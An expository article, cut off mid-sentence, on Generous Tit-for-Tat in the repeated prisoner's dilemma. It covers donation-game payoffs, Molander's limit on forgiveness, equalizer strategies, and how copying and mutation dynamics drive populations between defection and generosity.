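# Generous Tit-for-Tat and how learning rules affect the evolution of generosity

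## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ways players change strategy

Generous Tit-for-Tat (GTFT) is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players meet many times and each time decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help the other. A GTFT player always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it usually defects too, but cooperates with a fixed probability q, called its generosity or forgiveness. Plain Tit-for-Tat (TFT) always copies the other player's last move, so a single mistake can start a long run of retaliation between two TFT players.

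How much forgiveness lasts in a population depends on the game's payoffs and on how the players learn. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) simulated players who copy one another and found that those who look only at the latest payoff adopt less generous strategies than those who compare long-run averages. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) instead had players adjust their own strategies in small steps. For the same game, the population ended in universal defection if everyone learned at the same speed and close to GTFT if speeds varied.

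### The donation game

Most of this literature uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the donation game. In *The Calculus of Selfishness*, Sigmund (2010) gives an example in which two players decide simultaneously whether to pay 5 dollars so that the other receives 15. Each gains 10 dollars if both donate and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other player does, each is 5 dollars better off not donating, so two players who care only about their own money both defect and forgo the 10 dollars.

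In general, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the co-player b, where b is greater than c. The table shows the row player's four payoffs, along with the letters game theorists use for them in any prisoner's dilemma.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Reward R = b − c (10 dollars) | Sucker's payoff S = −c (−5 dollars) |
| **Player defects** | Temptation T = b (15 dollars) | Punishment P = 0 |

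A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The definition in the textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. The donation game always meets this condition, because 2(b − c) is larger than b − c.

### Why repetition matters

In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. In theory, players who know how many rounds they will play also defect in every round. If they know they will play six, both defect in the sixth because no round follows it. Their choices in the fifth then cannot influence the sixth, so both defect in the fifth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Sigmund finds this conclusion bizarre because the players are turning down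 10 dollars a round, but regards it as a side issue, since people in ongoing relationships rarely know which meeting will be their last.

The experimenter therefore throws a die after each round and stops the game on a six. The chance of another round, called the continuation probability δ, is then 5/6. The average length of a game, 1/(1 − δ), is still six rounds, but no round is certain to be the last, so a defector always risks losing out in later rounds.

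A TFT player cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. Against TFT, a player who always cooperates earns 10 dollars a round, or 60 over an average game, while a player who always defects earns 15 dollars in the first round and nothing afterwards. In general, steady cooperation earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) and constant defection earns b, so cooperation earns more if δ > c/b. With these dollar amounts c/b is 1/3, and the die gives a δ of 5/6, well above that threshold.

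This does not make cooperation inevitable. Against someone who always defects, a TFT player loses 5 dollars in the first round, while another defector would lose nothing. Each strategy is therefore the better response to itself. In a population that contains only these two strategies, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else, TFT players earn more on average only if they make up more than a tenth of the population. With more strategies available, the outcome is much more ambiguous. Wolfe and Plotkin cite the Folk Theorem, under which nearly any payoff that leaves each player at least as well off as they could guarantee themselves is the outcome of some equilibrium, provided the game is repeated for long enough. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which equilibrium a population will reach, so we also need an account of how players acquire their strategies.

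### Strategies as points in a square

A strategy for a repeated game may depend on the whole history of play, but most of the models are limited to reactive strategies, which depend only on the co-player's last move. A player with a reactive strategy cooperates with probability p if the co-player just cooperated and with probability q if the co-player just defected. The probability of cooperating on the first move must be set separately, but it hardly matters in long games. Each reactive strategy is a point in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The difference r = p − q measures responsiveness, or how strongly the player's move depends on the co-player's last move.

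| Strategy | (p, q) | r | Place in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, always defect | (0, 0) | 0 | Bottom left corner |
| ALLC, always cooperate | (1, 1) | 0 | Top right corner |
| TFT | (1, 0) | 1 | Bottom right corner |
| GTFT | (1, q), with q above 0 | 1 − q | Right edge, above TFT |

Players on the diagonal from ALLD to ALLC ignore the co-player. Moving up the right edge from TFT towards ALLC increases forgiveness and reduces responsiveness by the same amount. Generosity therefore always benefits defectors too, which limits how large q can safely be.

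The description also makes payoffs easy to compute. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which the two players cooperate in a very long game. Each player's rate follows from the other's:

x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Solving the pair gives x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂)/(1 − r₁r₂), and the first player earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round. *Direct Reciprocity* works through a match between a fairly generous player at (0.9, 0.3) and a more suspicious one at (0.7, 0.1), both with r = 0.6. The generous player cooperates in 9/16 of all rounds and the suspicious one in 7/16. With Sigmund's dollar amounts, the generous player earns 3.75 dollars a round and the suspicious one 6.25. In a direct encounter between equally responsive players, the less forgiving one therefore earns more. Any advantage of forgiveness must come from elsewhere, above all from how forgiving players do with each other.

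Memory-one strategies are a larger family, in which a player's move may depend on both players' moves in the last round. Each strategy is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the outcomes R, S, T and P. In this notation TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0). The best-known member outside the square is win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), also called Pavlov. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. It is called win-stay, lose-shift because the player repeats a move that earned one of the two higher payoffs, b or b − c, and switches after 0 or −c. No point in the square can represent this strategy, because the player's response to the other player's defection depends on whether the player defected too.

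### A feud after one mistake

Real players sometimes make a move they did not intend. In the table below, player A defects by mistake in round 2 (marked with an asterisk). Every other move follows the player's strategy. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A, TFT** | C | D* | C | D | C | D | C |
| **Player B, TFT** | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
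| | | | | | | | |
| **Player A, TFT** | C | D* | C | D | C | C | C |
| **Player B, GTFT** | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |

In the upper pair, B responds to A's mistaken defection by defecting in round 3, while A cooperates because B cooperated in the previous round. A then copies B's defection in round 4, B copies A's in round 5, and so on. Each player's payoff alternates between 15 dollars and −5, an average of (b − c)/2, or 5 dollars a round instead of 10. The same thing happens if A cooperates but B misreads the move as a defection.

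Only another mistake can end this, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long game, even rare errors leave two TFT players cooperating only half of the time, no more than if they tossed a coin for every move, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also notes. In the donation game, this halves their payoff compared with steady cooperation. Sigmund put the loss at 25 percent in an interview for Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, but that figure applies to another common set of payoffs, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where coin-tossers average 2.25 points and steady cooperators 3.

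Now B uses GTFT, with q equal to one third. According to Discover, the Swedish scientist Per Molander had arrived at this rate by the early 1980s. In the lower pair of the table, B retaliates in round 3 and A retaliates in round 4, but B forgives in round 5. A copies B's cooperation from round 4, so both players cooperate in round 5 and from then on. B gets a chance to forgive every second round until the feud ends. On average B retaliates (1 − q)/q times before forgiving, here twice, and each retaliation costs both players 10 dollars compared with two rounds of cooperation. One forgiving player is enough to end the feud, but if both use GTFT, chances to end it come twice as often.

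The equations for x₁ and x₂ show how much this raises payoffs when errors keep occurring. If each player makes the wrong move one time in a hundred, two TFT players cooperate in 50 percent of rounds and earn 5 dollars a round, while two GTFT players with q = 1/3 cooperate in about 97 percent and earn 9.7 dollars.

Win-stay, lose-shift repairs the mistake differently. After A defects by mistake, both players defect for one round because their previous moves differed. Their moves now match, so both return to cooperation in the following round. This repair involves no chance. Win-stay, lose-shift players also exploit an ALLC player after a mistake, since defecting against unconditional cooperation continually earns the highest payoff. They do badly against ALLD because they cooperate every second round and get nothing in return.

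### How players change strategy

So far, players have kept the same strategy throughout a game. A GTFT player who forgives has not changed strategy, because occasional forgiveness is part of GTFT. This section also treats win-stay, lose-shift as a fixed strategy, although Sigmund describes it as the simplest conceivable learning mechanism.

Players change strategy on a second, longer time scale. In the usual arrangement, as Glynatsi and colleagues describe it, players with fixed strategies meet and collect payoffs on the short time scale, then revise their strategies on the long one based on what they earned. This separation lets the modeller compute the payoffs for every pair of strategies before working out which strategies spread. The procedure for revising strategies is the learning rule, and the literature on forgiveness contains four main kinds.

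- **Copying others.** A player compares payoffs with another member of the population and may take over that player's strategy.
- **Testing alternatives oneself.** A player compares the present payoff with what a different strategy would have earned in the same situation, a procedure that *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) treats under the name introspection dynamics.
- **Following the payoff gradient.** A player works out which small change in p and q would raise the payoff fastest and takes a step in that direction, with a length that depends on the player's learning rate.
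- **Learning the value of moves.** A player keeps a running estimate of what cooperating and defecting are worth in each situation, and corrects it after seeing the results.

These rules differ in what a player has to know. A player who copies others must see their strategies and payoffs but does not need to understand the game, while one who follows the gradient needs no role model but must be able to tell how a small change in strategy would affect the payoff. Sigmund stresses that copying produces no new strategies, so modellers usually let players try a random one now and then.

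Several of the models share one formula for deciding whether a player switches, the Fermi function:

probability of switching = 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

When a player copies others, the payoff difference is the role model's payoff minus the player's own. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) applies the same formula to players who test alternative strategies. For them, the difference is what the alternative would earn minus what the current strategy earns. The selection strength β sets how much payoffs affect the decision. At β = 0, they have no effect and the player switches with probability one half. As β grows, the player becomes more likely to adopt a better strategy and less likely to adopt a worse one.

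Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1. A player stuck in a TFT feud earns 1 per round on average, and meets a role model who earns 2 from steady cooperation. With β = 1, the player copies the role model with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. A player earning 2 would copy one earning 1 about 27 percent of the time. With β = 0.1 the first probability falls to 52 percent, and with β = 10 it exceeds 99.99 percent. The probability of copying depends only on the product of β and the payoff difference, so multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying β by five. Judging how strong selection is therefore requires knowing both β and the size of the payoffs.

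## How much forgiveness a reciprocator can afford

Forgiveness shortens feuds, but it also benefits defectors. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, asked how much a player can forgive. He showed that even extremely rare mistakes sharply lower TFT's payoffs, and that a player can restore them with some unconditional generosity without being exploited.

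Molander's generous players mix TFT with ALLC, which is equivalent to playing (1, q), since TFT and ALLC differ only in how they respond to a defection. The more ALLC in the mixture, the better they do with each other. But if they become too generous, "stingy" players, who mix TFT with defection, earn more against them than a TFT player would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molander calculated the mixture that gives generous players the highest payoff with each other without giving stingy players this advantage.

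Biologists reached the same strategy in a different way. *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) argues that biological encounters always involve some noise, and analyses all strategies that depend only on the opponent's previous move. In another paper that year, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied how such strategies evolve. Some of their 1992 simulations ended close to Molander's strategy, which they named Generous Tit-for-Tat.

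### The limit in the donation game

Suppose that everyone in a large population plays GTFT and cooperates in the first round, and that one player switches to ALLD. Glynatsi and colleagues compare the two payoffs per round. The GTFT players almost always meet each other, so they earn b − c. The defector pays nothing and receives b in the first round, and then again with probability q in every later round. First rounds make up a share 1 − δ of all rounds, so the defector earns on average

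(1 − δ + δq)b

This is less than b − c if

q < 1 − c/(δb)

When b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and two GTFT players each earn 2 per round. If they forgive a defection with probability q = 1/3, a defector playing against them earns (0.1 + 0.3) × 3 = 1.2 per round. At q = 0.8 the defector earns 2.46, more than a GTFT player earns. The two payoffs are equal at q = 1 − 1/2.7, so a reciprocator can forgive up to about 63% of defections before defectors do better. With Sigmund's dollar amounts and a die that ends the game on a six, the limit is 0.6.

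The next table gives the largest safe q for other games.

| b/c | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | Very long games (δ close to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | None | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| **10** | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The limit rises with b/c because a defector loses more each time the co-player withholds help. It is lower in short games, where the benefit a defector gets in the first round makes up more of its total payoff. If δ is below c/b, even TFT cannot resist defectors. These results assume that players compare average payoffs. Glynatsi and colleagues derive a different limit for players who look only at their latest payoff.

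### Other prisoner's dilemmas

For very long games with any payoffs T > R > P > S, Molander's limit is the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

Each number rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proves that against a player who reacts only to the co-player's last move, at least one best reply involves no chance and depends only on the replier's own last move. This makes the claim easy to check, because such a reply can produce only three long-run patterns: steady cooperation, steady defection, or alternation between the two.

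Steady cooperation against GTFT earns R per round. A steady defector earns T in a share q of the rounds and P in the rest, which is no better than R if qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R. Solving for q gives the second number. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns T when defecting, because the GTFT player is responding to cooperation and is certain to cooperate. In the next round the alternator cooperates while the GTFT player responds to the defection, so the alternator earns R with probability q and S otherwise. The two rounds together are no better than mutual cooperation if T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, and solving for q gives the first number.

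With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the first number is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. The limit is therefore one third, the rate that Discover attributed to Molander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives 25 percent for these payoffs, although its own formula gives one third. If q were 0.4, a steady defector would earn 2.6 per round, still less than the 3 from cooperation, while a player who defected every second round would earn 3.1. As q rises in this game, alternating therefore earns more than cooperation before steady defection does. With payoffs of 6, 4, 3 and 0, which the lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* also use, the first number is 1/2 and the second is 1/3, so steady defection is the first to earn more than cooperation.

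The first number is above zero only if 2R > T + S, which is the extra condition in the textbook definition of the game. In the donation game, both numbers equal 1 − c/b. We get the same limit from the defector's payoff when δ is close to 1.

A player who remembers more than one round can react more mildly to a single defection. In the donation game, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues find that a reciprocator who looks at the co-player's last two moves may cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b after two defections. After one cooperation and one defection, the probability may be at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders. With b = 3 and c = 1, these limits are 2/3 and 5/6. The milder response still deters defection because it lasts longer. At the limit, each defection reduces the reciprocator's cooperation by c/(2b) in each of two rounds, so the defector loses c in total, exactly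 the amount saved by defecting.

### Recovery from mistakes

If two players use the same reactive strategy, both cooperate at the same long-run rate x. The earlier pair of equations then becomes x = q + rx, so

x = q/(1 − r)

If ε is the chance of defecting by mistake after the co-player has cooperated, then p = 1 − ε, 1 − r = q + ε, and the rate is q/(q + ε). The rate therefore depends on the size of q relative to ε.

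When TFT makes mistakes in both directions, q equals ε, so the rate is one half however small ε is. This is why Molander found serious damage at arbitrarily low noise. If a player's q is fixed above zero, the rate approaches 1 as mistakes become rarer. According to the lecture notes, payoffs behave irregularly at TFT's corner of the square. A strategy with q close to 0 and p below 1 earns nearly the punishment P against itself, while one with p close to 1 and q above 0 earns nearly the reward R, even though both strategies can be very close to TFT.

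The table shows the effect of forgiveness in a very long game with b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.99. The values of q include mistakes. The last column is for a defector who never makes mistakes.

| q | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff of each | Payoff of a defector against one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01 (TFT)** | 50% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| **0.05** | 83% | 1.67 | 0.15 |
| **0.10** | 91% | 1.82 | 0.30 |
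| **1/3** | 97% | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| **0.657 (the limit)** | 98.5% | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| **0.99 (ALLC)** | 99% | 1.98 | 2.97 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from a small amount of it. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the players' payoff with each other by 0.82, while going from one third to Molander's limit adds only 0.03. The defector's payoff grows in proportion to q throughout. The limit is therefore best seen as a maximum, and a player does better to stay well below it if mistakes are rare and some defectors are present.

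Tournament evidence also supports forgiveness under noise, though not GTFT specifically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donninger's tournament, in which each move had a 10 percent chance of being altered. TFT came sixth out of 21 strategies. Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, did better, but so did two versions of a program that estimates how responsive its opponent has been.

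Players can also end feuds without being generous to defectors. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse Contrite Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that Robert Sugden proposed in 1986. Its players keep track of who is in good standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing, then cooperates in the next round and accepts the other's retaliation, which does not count as an offence. After that both cooperate again. But if one player wrongly believes that the other has defected, they fall into the same feud as two TFT players. GTFT avoids this because its players forgive real and imagined defections alike.

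### Why responsiveness matters

The equation for the co-player's cooperation rate, x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, also explains where the limit on forgiveness comes from. Substituting for x₂ in player 1's payoff, bx₂ − cx₁, gives

payoff of player 1 = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁

The first term is what player 1 receives from the co-player's forgiveness, and only the second term depends on player 1's rate of cooperation. As Wolfe and Plotkin explain, each additional unit of cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by c and raises it by br₂, because the co-player responds with r₂ units. Cooperating more therefore increases player 1's payoff only if r₂ is greater than c/b.

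With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for responsiveness is 1/3. A GTFT player with q = 1/3 has a responsiveness of 2/3, so one unit of cooperation costs the co-player 1 and returns 2. Against this player, a defector earns 1 per round, a player who cooperates at random half the time earns 1.5, and a steady cooperator earns 2. If q is 0.8, responsiveness is only 0.2 and a unit of cooperation returns 0.6, so a defector earns 2.4 while a steady cooperator still earns 2.

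Forgiveness does not harm cooperation as long as the player remains responsive enough. For a player with p = 1, the condition r > c/b is the same as q < 1 − c/b. In shorter games the threshold for r rises to c/(δb), because the co-player can respond only if there is another round.

Mistakes also reduce responsiveness. A TFT player who makes the wrong move with probability ε cooperates with probability 1 − ε after a cooperation and ε after a defection, so r = 1 − 2ε. If the player also intends to forgive a fraction f of defections, r = (1 − 2ε)(1 − f). With b = 3 and c = 1, the largest f that keeps r at or above 1/3 is 0.67 without mistakes, 0.58 if one move in ten goes wrong and 0.33 if one in four does. It falls to zero when one move in three goes wrong.

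So the common advice to be more forgiving in a noisy world holds only up to a certain level of noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point and cites a simulation by Kollock in which stinginess did better than forgiveness at high noise. Bendor, Kramer and Swistak objected that the strategies in that simulation were not representative. The arithmetic supports the direction of Kollock's result, at least for reactive players in the donation game, but it does not show how common such high error rates are.

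### Equalizers

If the co-player's responsiveness is exactly c/b, the second term of the payoff formula disappears, and player 1 earns bq₂ with any strategy. Against GTFT at its forgiveness limit of 1 − c/b, this is b − c, so defectors, cooperators and players who choose by coin toss all earn what each player gets when both cooperate in every round.

Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers. They prove that in any infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with a memory-one strategy can fix the co-player's average payoff at any chosen value π between P and R. The player compares the co-player's payoff in each round with π. If the co-player earned more than π, the player becomes less likely to cooperate in the next round, in proportion to the excess, and if the co-player earned less, the player becomes more likely to cooperate. A probability cannot keep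 rising or falling, so these changes must cancel out over time and the co-player's average payoff must approach π.

With b = 3 and c = 1, GTFT's limit is q = 2/3 and π is 2. At this limit, a co-player who defects while the GTFT player cooperates earns 3, which is 1 more than π, and the GTFT player's probability of cooperating then drops from 1 to 2/3. A co-player who cooperates while the GTFT player defects earns −1, which is 3 less than π, and that probability rises from 0 to 1. If both defect, the co-player earns 0, which is 2 less than π, and the probability rises from 0 to 2/3.

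In the donation game, the reactive equalizers form a line from (c/b, 0) to (1, 1 − c/b). In the example, a player at (2/3, 1/3) fixes every co-player's payoff at 1 per round, and a player at (1/3, 0) fixes it at 0.

GTFT's limit on forgiveness does not always produce an equalizer, however. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and q = 1/3, a cooperator and an alternator both earn 3 against GTFT, but a steady defector earns only 2.33. Under the theorem, a player who gives every co-player 3 and forgives one third of defections when it cooperated itself must forgive two thirds when both players defected. A reactive player cannot do this, because it responds only to its co-player's last move.

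Two equalizer players are in a Nash equilibrium, but as Boerlijst and colleagues observe, neither has a reason to keep its strategy, because switching would not lower its payoff. If both switch, they will probably leave the equilibrium. The same is true of a population of GTFT players at the limit. Defectors earn as much from GTFT players as everyone else does, so selection does not remove them.

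### All equilibria among reactive strategies

GTFT is one of many equilibria. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) identifies all the symmetric ones, meaning strategies that are a best reply to themselves. The result covers infinitely repeated games with any finite number of actions, in which each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the other player's. The donation game qualifies because cooperating adds −c to a player's own payoff and b to the other player's.

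The proof first shows that a player's payoff against a reactive strategy depends only on how often the player uses each action. Any strategy, including the reactive strategy itself, therefore earns a weighted average of what the unconditional strategies (ALLC and ALLD in the donation game) would earn against it. So a reactive strategy can be a best reply to itself only if every action it uses would, if played constantly, earn the highest payoff against it.

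With two actions there are three possibilities. The strategy may only cooperate against itself, only defect, or do both.

| Equilibrium | Conditions | Location for b = 3, c = 1 | Payoff against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b | Right edge, from (1, 0) to (1, 2/3) | b − c |
| **Defecting** | q = 0 and p ≤ c/b | Bottom edge, from (0, 0) to (1/3, 0) | 0 |
| **Equalizer** | p − q = c/b, with p below 1 and q above 0 | Line between (1/3, 0) and (1, 2/3) | bq |

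TFT counts as cooperative only if its players start by cooperating. The two end points of the equalizer line also fix the co-player's payoff, but they belong to the cooperative and defecting classes because Lesigang and colleagues assign each equilibrium to the class with the fewest actions.

In the square, the equilibria form an unbroken path from ALLD along the bottom edge, up the equalizer line to the right edge, and down that edge to TFT. At any other point, a player can earn more by switching strategies. With b = 3 and c = 1, two players using (0.9, 0.3) cooperate in three quarters of the rounds and earn 1.5 each. Their responsiveness of 0.6 is above the threshold, so a player who switched to ALLC would earn 1.7. Two players using (0.7, 0.6) earn 1.33 each, but their responsiveness is only 0.1, so a player who switched to ALLD would earn 1.8. ALLC is not an equilibrium for the same reason,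 since its responsiveness is 0.

Lesigang and colleagues tested how easily mutants displace these equilibria in a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative action. They generated 100 equilibria of each class and exposed each to 100,000 random mutants in a population of 100 players who copy one another. Mutants took over equalizers more often than any other class. This fits the argument that players have no incentive to keep playing an equalizer, although the experiment covered only a three-action game and one kind of learning.

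### Which equilibrium do players reach?

Two players at the same point on the equalizer line cooperate in a share q/(1 − c/b) of the rounds, which ranges from 0 to 1 along the line. Every level of cooperation is therefore possible in equilibrium even among simple reactive strategies, roughly as the Folk Theorem leads us to expect. On the cooperative edge, players with q = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 all earn b − c with each other if nobody makes mistakes, so payoffs give them no reason to prefer one level of forgiveness to another.

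Nor does a strategy's ability to resist defectors tell us whether it can become established among them. In a very long game, a GTFT player loses qc per round against ALLD. In a mixed population of the two strategies, GTFT players earn more on average only if their share exceeds

qc/((b − c)(1 − q))

The share of GTFT players needed to get started among defectors rises with q, their probability of forgiving a defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, it is about 6 percent for q = 0.1, 25 percent for q = 1/3 and 75 percent for q = 0.6. Boerlijst and colleagues note that GTFT does very poorly among defectors and needs some other strategy to create favorable conditions first.

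The outcome thus depends on how players move through the square, which differs between learning rules. For each rule, we need to know how much forgiveness can persist once players have it, and whether the rule brings players to a forgiving strategy in the first place.

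## Copying strategies that earn more on average

In the standard model of copying, players compare average payoffs against the whole population and tend to take over the strategies that earn more. For a very large population, modellers usually describe this process with the replicator equation:

growth rate of a strategy's share = the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff

If 10 percent of players use a strategy that earns 0.2 more than the average, its share at first grows by 2 percentage points per unit of time. The equation contains no mutation, so a strategy that nobody uses cannot spread.

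### From defection to GTFT

Nowak and Sigmund applied this equation to reactive strategies in their 1992 paper *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. According to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2018), Nowak and Sigmund picked 99 random points in the square and added (0.99, 0.01), a TFT player who makes the wrong move one time in a hundred. They left out exact TFT because its payoff against itself in an endless game depends on the opening moves. All 100 strategies started with equal shares of the population, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

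At first, strategies far from ALLD lost most of their share, and the strategy closest to ALLD seemed about to eliminate the rest. Then the near-TFT strategy began to grow and looked likely to win. After a much longer time it declined too, and the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) drove out all the others.

Defectors do well early because the starting strategies are random. Random strategies are, on average, as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation, so cooperating with them brings no reward. Against strategies spread evenly over the square, ALLD earns 3 per round, TFT about 2.2 and ALLC 1.5. But as defectors spread, they displace the players they exploit, and then they mostly meet each other and earn 1.

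The next table explains the later phases. It shows what the strategy in each row earns per round against the strategy in each column.

| | Against near-TFT | Against ALLD | Against GTFT (q = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-TFT** | 2.25 | 0.99 | 2.999 |
| **ALLD** | 1.04 | 1 | 2.33 |
| **GTFT (q = 1/3)** | 2.95 | 0.67 | 3 |

Near-TFT players earn almost as much against defectors as defectors do, and they earn far more with each other. In a population of only these two strategies, near-TFT grows as soon as its share exceeds 0.8 percent. GTFT loses more to defectors and would need a share of one third to grow. But GTFT players earn more than near-TFT players against near-TFT opponents, and very slightly more against GTFT opponents. Near-TFT therefore displaces the defectors, and GTFT then replaces near-TFT.

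Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that this can happen with just these three strategies, for a wide range of payoffs and any sufficiently small error rates. If the generous strategy's q is below Molander's limit, a region of starting mixtures leads to a population of only generous players, while other mixtures still end in universal defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a strategy that forgives somewhat more than a third of defections can also help to eliminate ALLD, but near-TFT then survives alongside it.

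### The cycle of defection, TFT and growing forgiveness

GTFT's victory in the 1992 simulation was final because no new strategies could appear. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*, let new strategies appear in a population of limited size. All players start with the same strategy. One player then tries a mutant strategy from anywhere in the square. The mutant strategy either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next one arrives.

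The Moran process gives the chance that a mutant strategy takes over the population. At each step, a randomly chosen player switches to another player's strategy, and players with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. In a population of N players, a mutant that always earns the same as everyone else takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours a mutant if its chance is higher than that.

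Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated these chances for 100 players who can choose only ALLD, TFT, ALLC or the reverse of TFT. With c/b = 0.6 and a 1 percent error rate, a TFT mutant takes over a population of defectors with probability 1.3 percent, compared with 1 percent for a neutral mutant. ALLC replaces TFT with probability 1.7 percent, and ALLD replaces ALLC with probability 5.3 percent. The population cycles through these three strategies and spends 62 percent of the time at ALLD. It is slow to leave ALLD because TFT players gain nothing until there are at least two of them, whereas a single ALLC player among TFT players, or a single defector among ALLC players, has an immediate advantage.

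When players can use any reactive strategy, populations move from TFT back to defection by way of GTFT. Mistakes lower players' payoffs in a population near TFT, so more forgiving mutants earn more and tend to take over. Once players cooperate almost all of the time, further forgiveness barely changes their payoffs. Without mistakes it doesn't change them at all, so a more forgiving strategy and a less forgiving one each replace the other with probability 1/N, and forgiveness drifts up and down by chance.

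Mistakes push this drift slightly upward. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and p = 0.99, and everyone forgives one third of defections. A mutant who forgives 60 percent restores cooperation faster and cooperates in 98.1 percent of rounds instead of 97.1 percent. Since the other players are still responsive enough to reward cooperation, the mutant earns about 0.01 more per round than they do.

Neither chance nor this small advantage keeps q below 1 − c/b. When q exceeds that limit, defectors earn more than the generous players and can take over. If they do, cooperation does not recover until another strategy close to TFT appears. Drift towards less forgiveness is less dangerous, because a less forgiving reciprocator still deters defectors.

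Imhof and Nowak tested the role of individual strategies with "knock-out experiments", named after the genetic technique of disabling a gene to find out what it does. They found that TFT is only a weak catalyst for the emergence of cooperation, while ALLC is a strong catalyst for defection. These results fit the cycle, because many moderately responsive strategies can lead a population out of defection, but excessive forgiveness makes it easy for defectors to return.

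Higher costs make the cooperative phase harder to reach and easier to lose. Cooperating more earns a player more only against opponents whose responsiveness exceeds c/b. Strategies that responsive fill 32 percent of the square when c/b is 0.2, but only 8 percent when it is 0.6. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, populations at the lower cost clustered around two kinds of strategy, one near ALLD and the other generous. At the higher cost, they mostly defected.

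These results assume that each mutant either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that estimated mutation rates are far too high for this assumption. It also finds that frequent mutations keep many strategies in the population at once, and that this diversity helps cooperation. Models that assume rare mutations may therefore make cooperation look harder to sustain than it is.

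### Population size and the safe level of forgiveness

Molander's limit ensures that a lone defector earns no more than the generous players around it. But in a finite population, a mutant that does poorly at first can still become common by chance. Stewart and Plotkin therefore used a stricter test in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). They call a strategy evolutionary robust if no mutant can replace it with a probability above 1/N, where N is the population size.

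They applied the test to zero-determinant strategies, a family that Press and Dyson had described in 2012. A player with such a strategy forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. For the generous members of the family, the relation is

(b − c) − co-player's payoff = χ × [(b − c) − own payoff]

where χ lies between 0 and 1. If the co-player defects now and then, both players earn less than b − c, but the generous player loses more.

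GTFT belongs to this family in the donation game. When the co-player withholds cooperation once, on average the co-player loses br − c and the GTFT player loses b − cr, so χ = (br − c)/(b − cr). This ratio falls from 1 for TFT to 0 at Molander's limit, where the co-player loses nothing by defecting.

Stewart and Plotkin proved that, if selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust when

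χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

For GTFT, this condition becomes an upper limit on forgiveness:

q ≤ (1 − χ)(b − c)/(b + χc), with χ = (N + 1)/(2N − 1)

The table shows this limit for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Population size | Largest robust q |
|---|---|
| **3** | 0.11 |
| **10** | 0.24 |
| **100** | 0.28 |
| **Very large** | 0.29 |

Even in a very large population, the largest robust q is only 2/7, compared with Molander's limit of 2/3. Part of the reason is that under weak selection mutants often become common by chance, so their payoffs with each other also matter. In a large population, selection favours a mutant if

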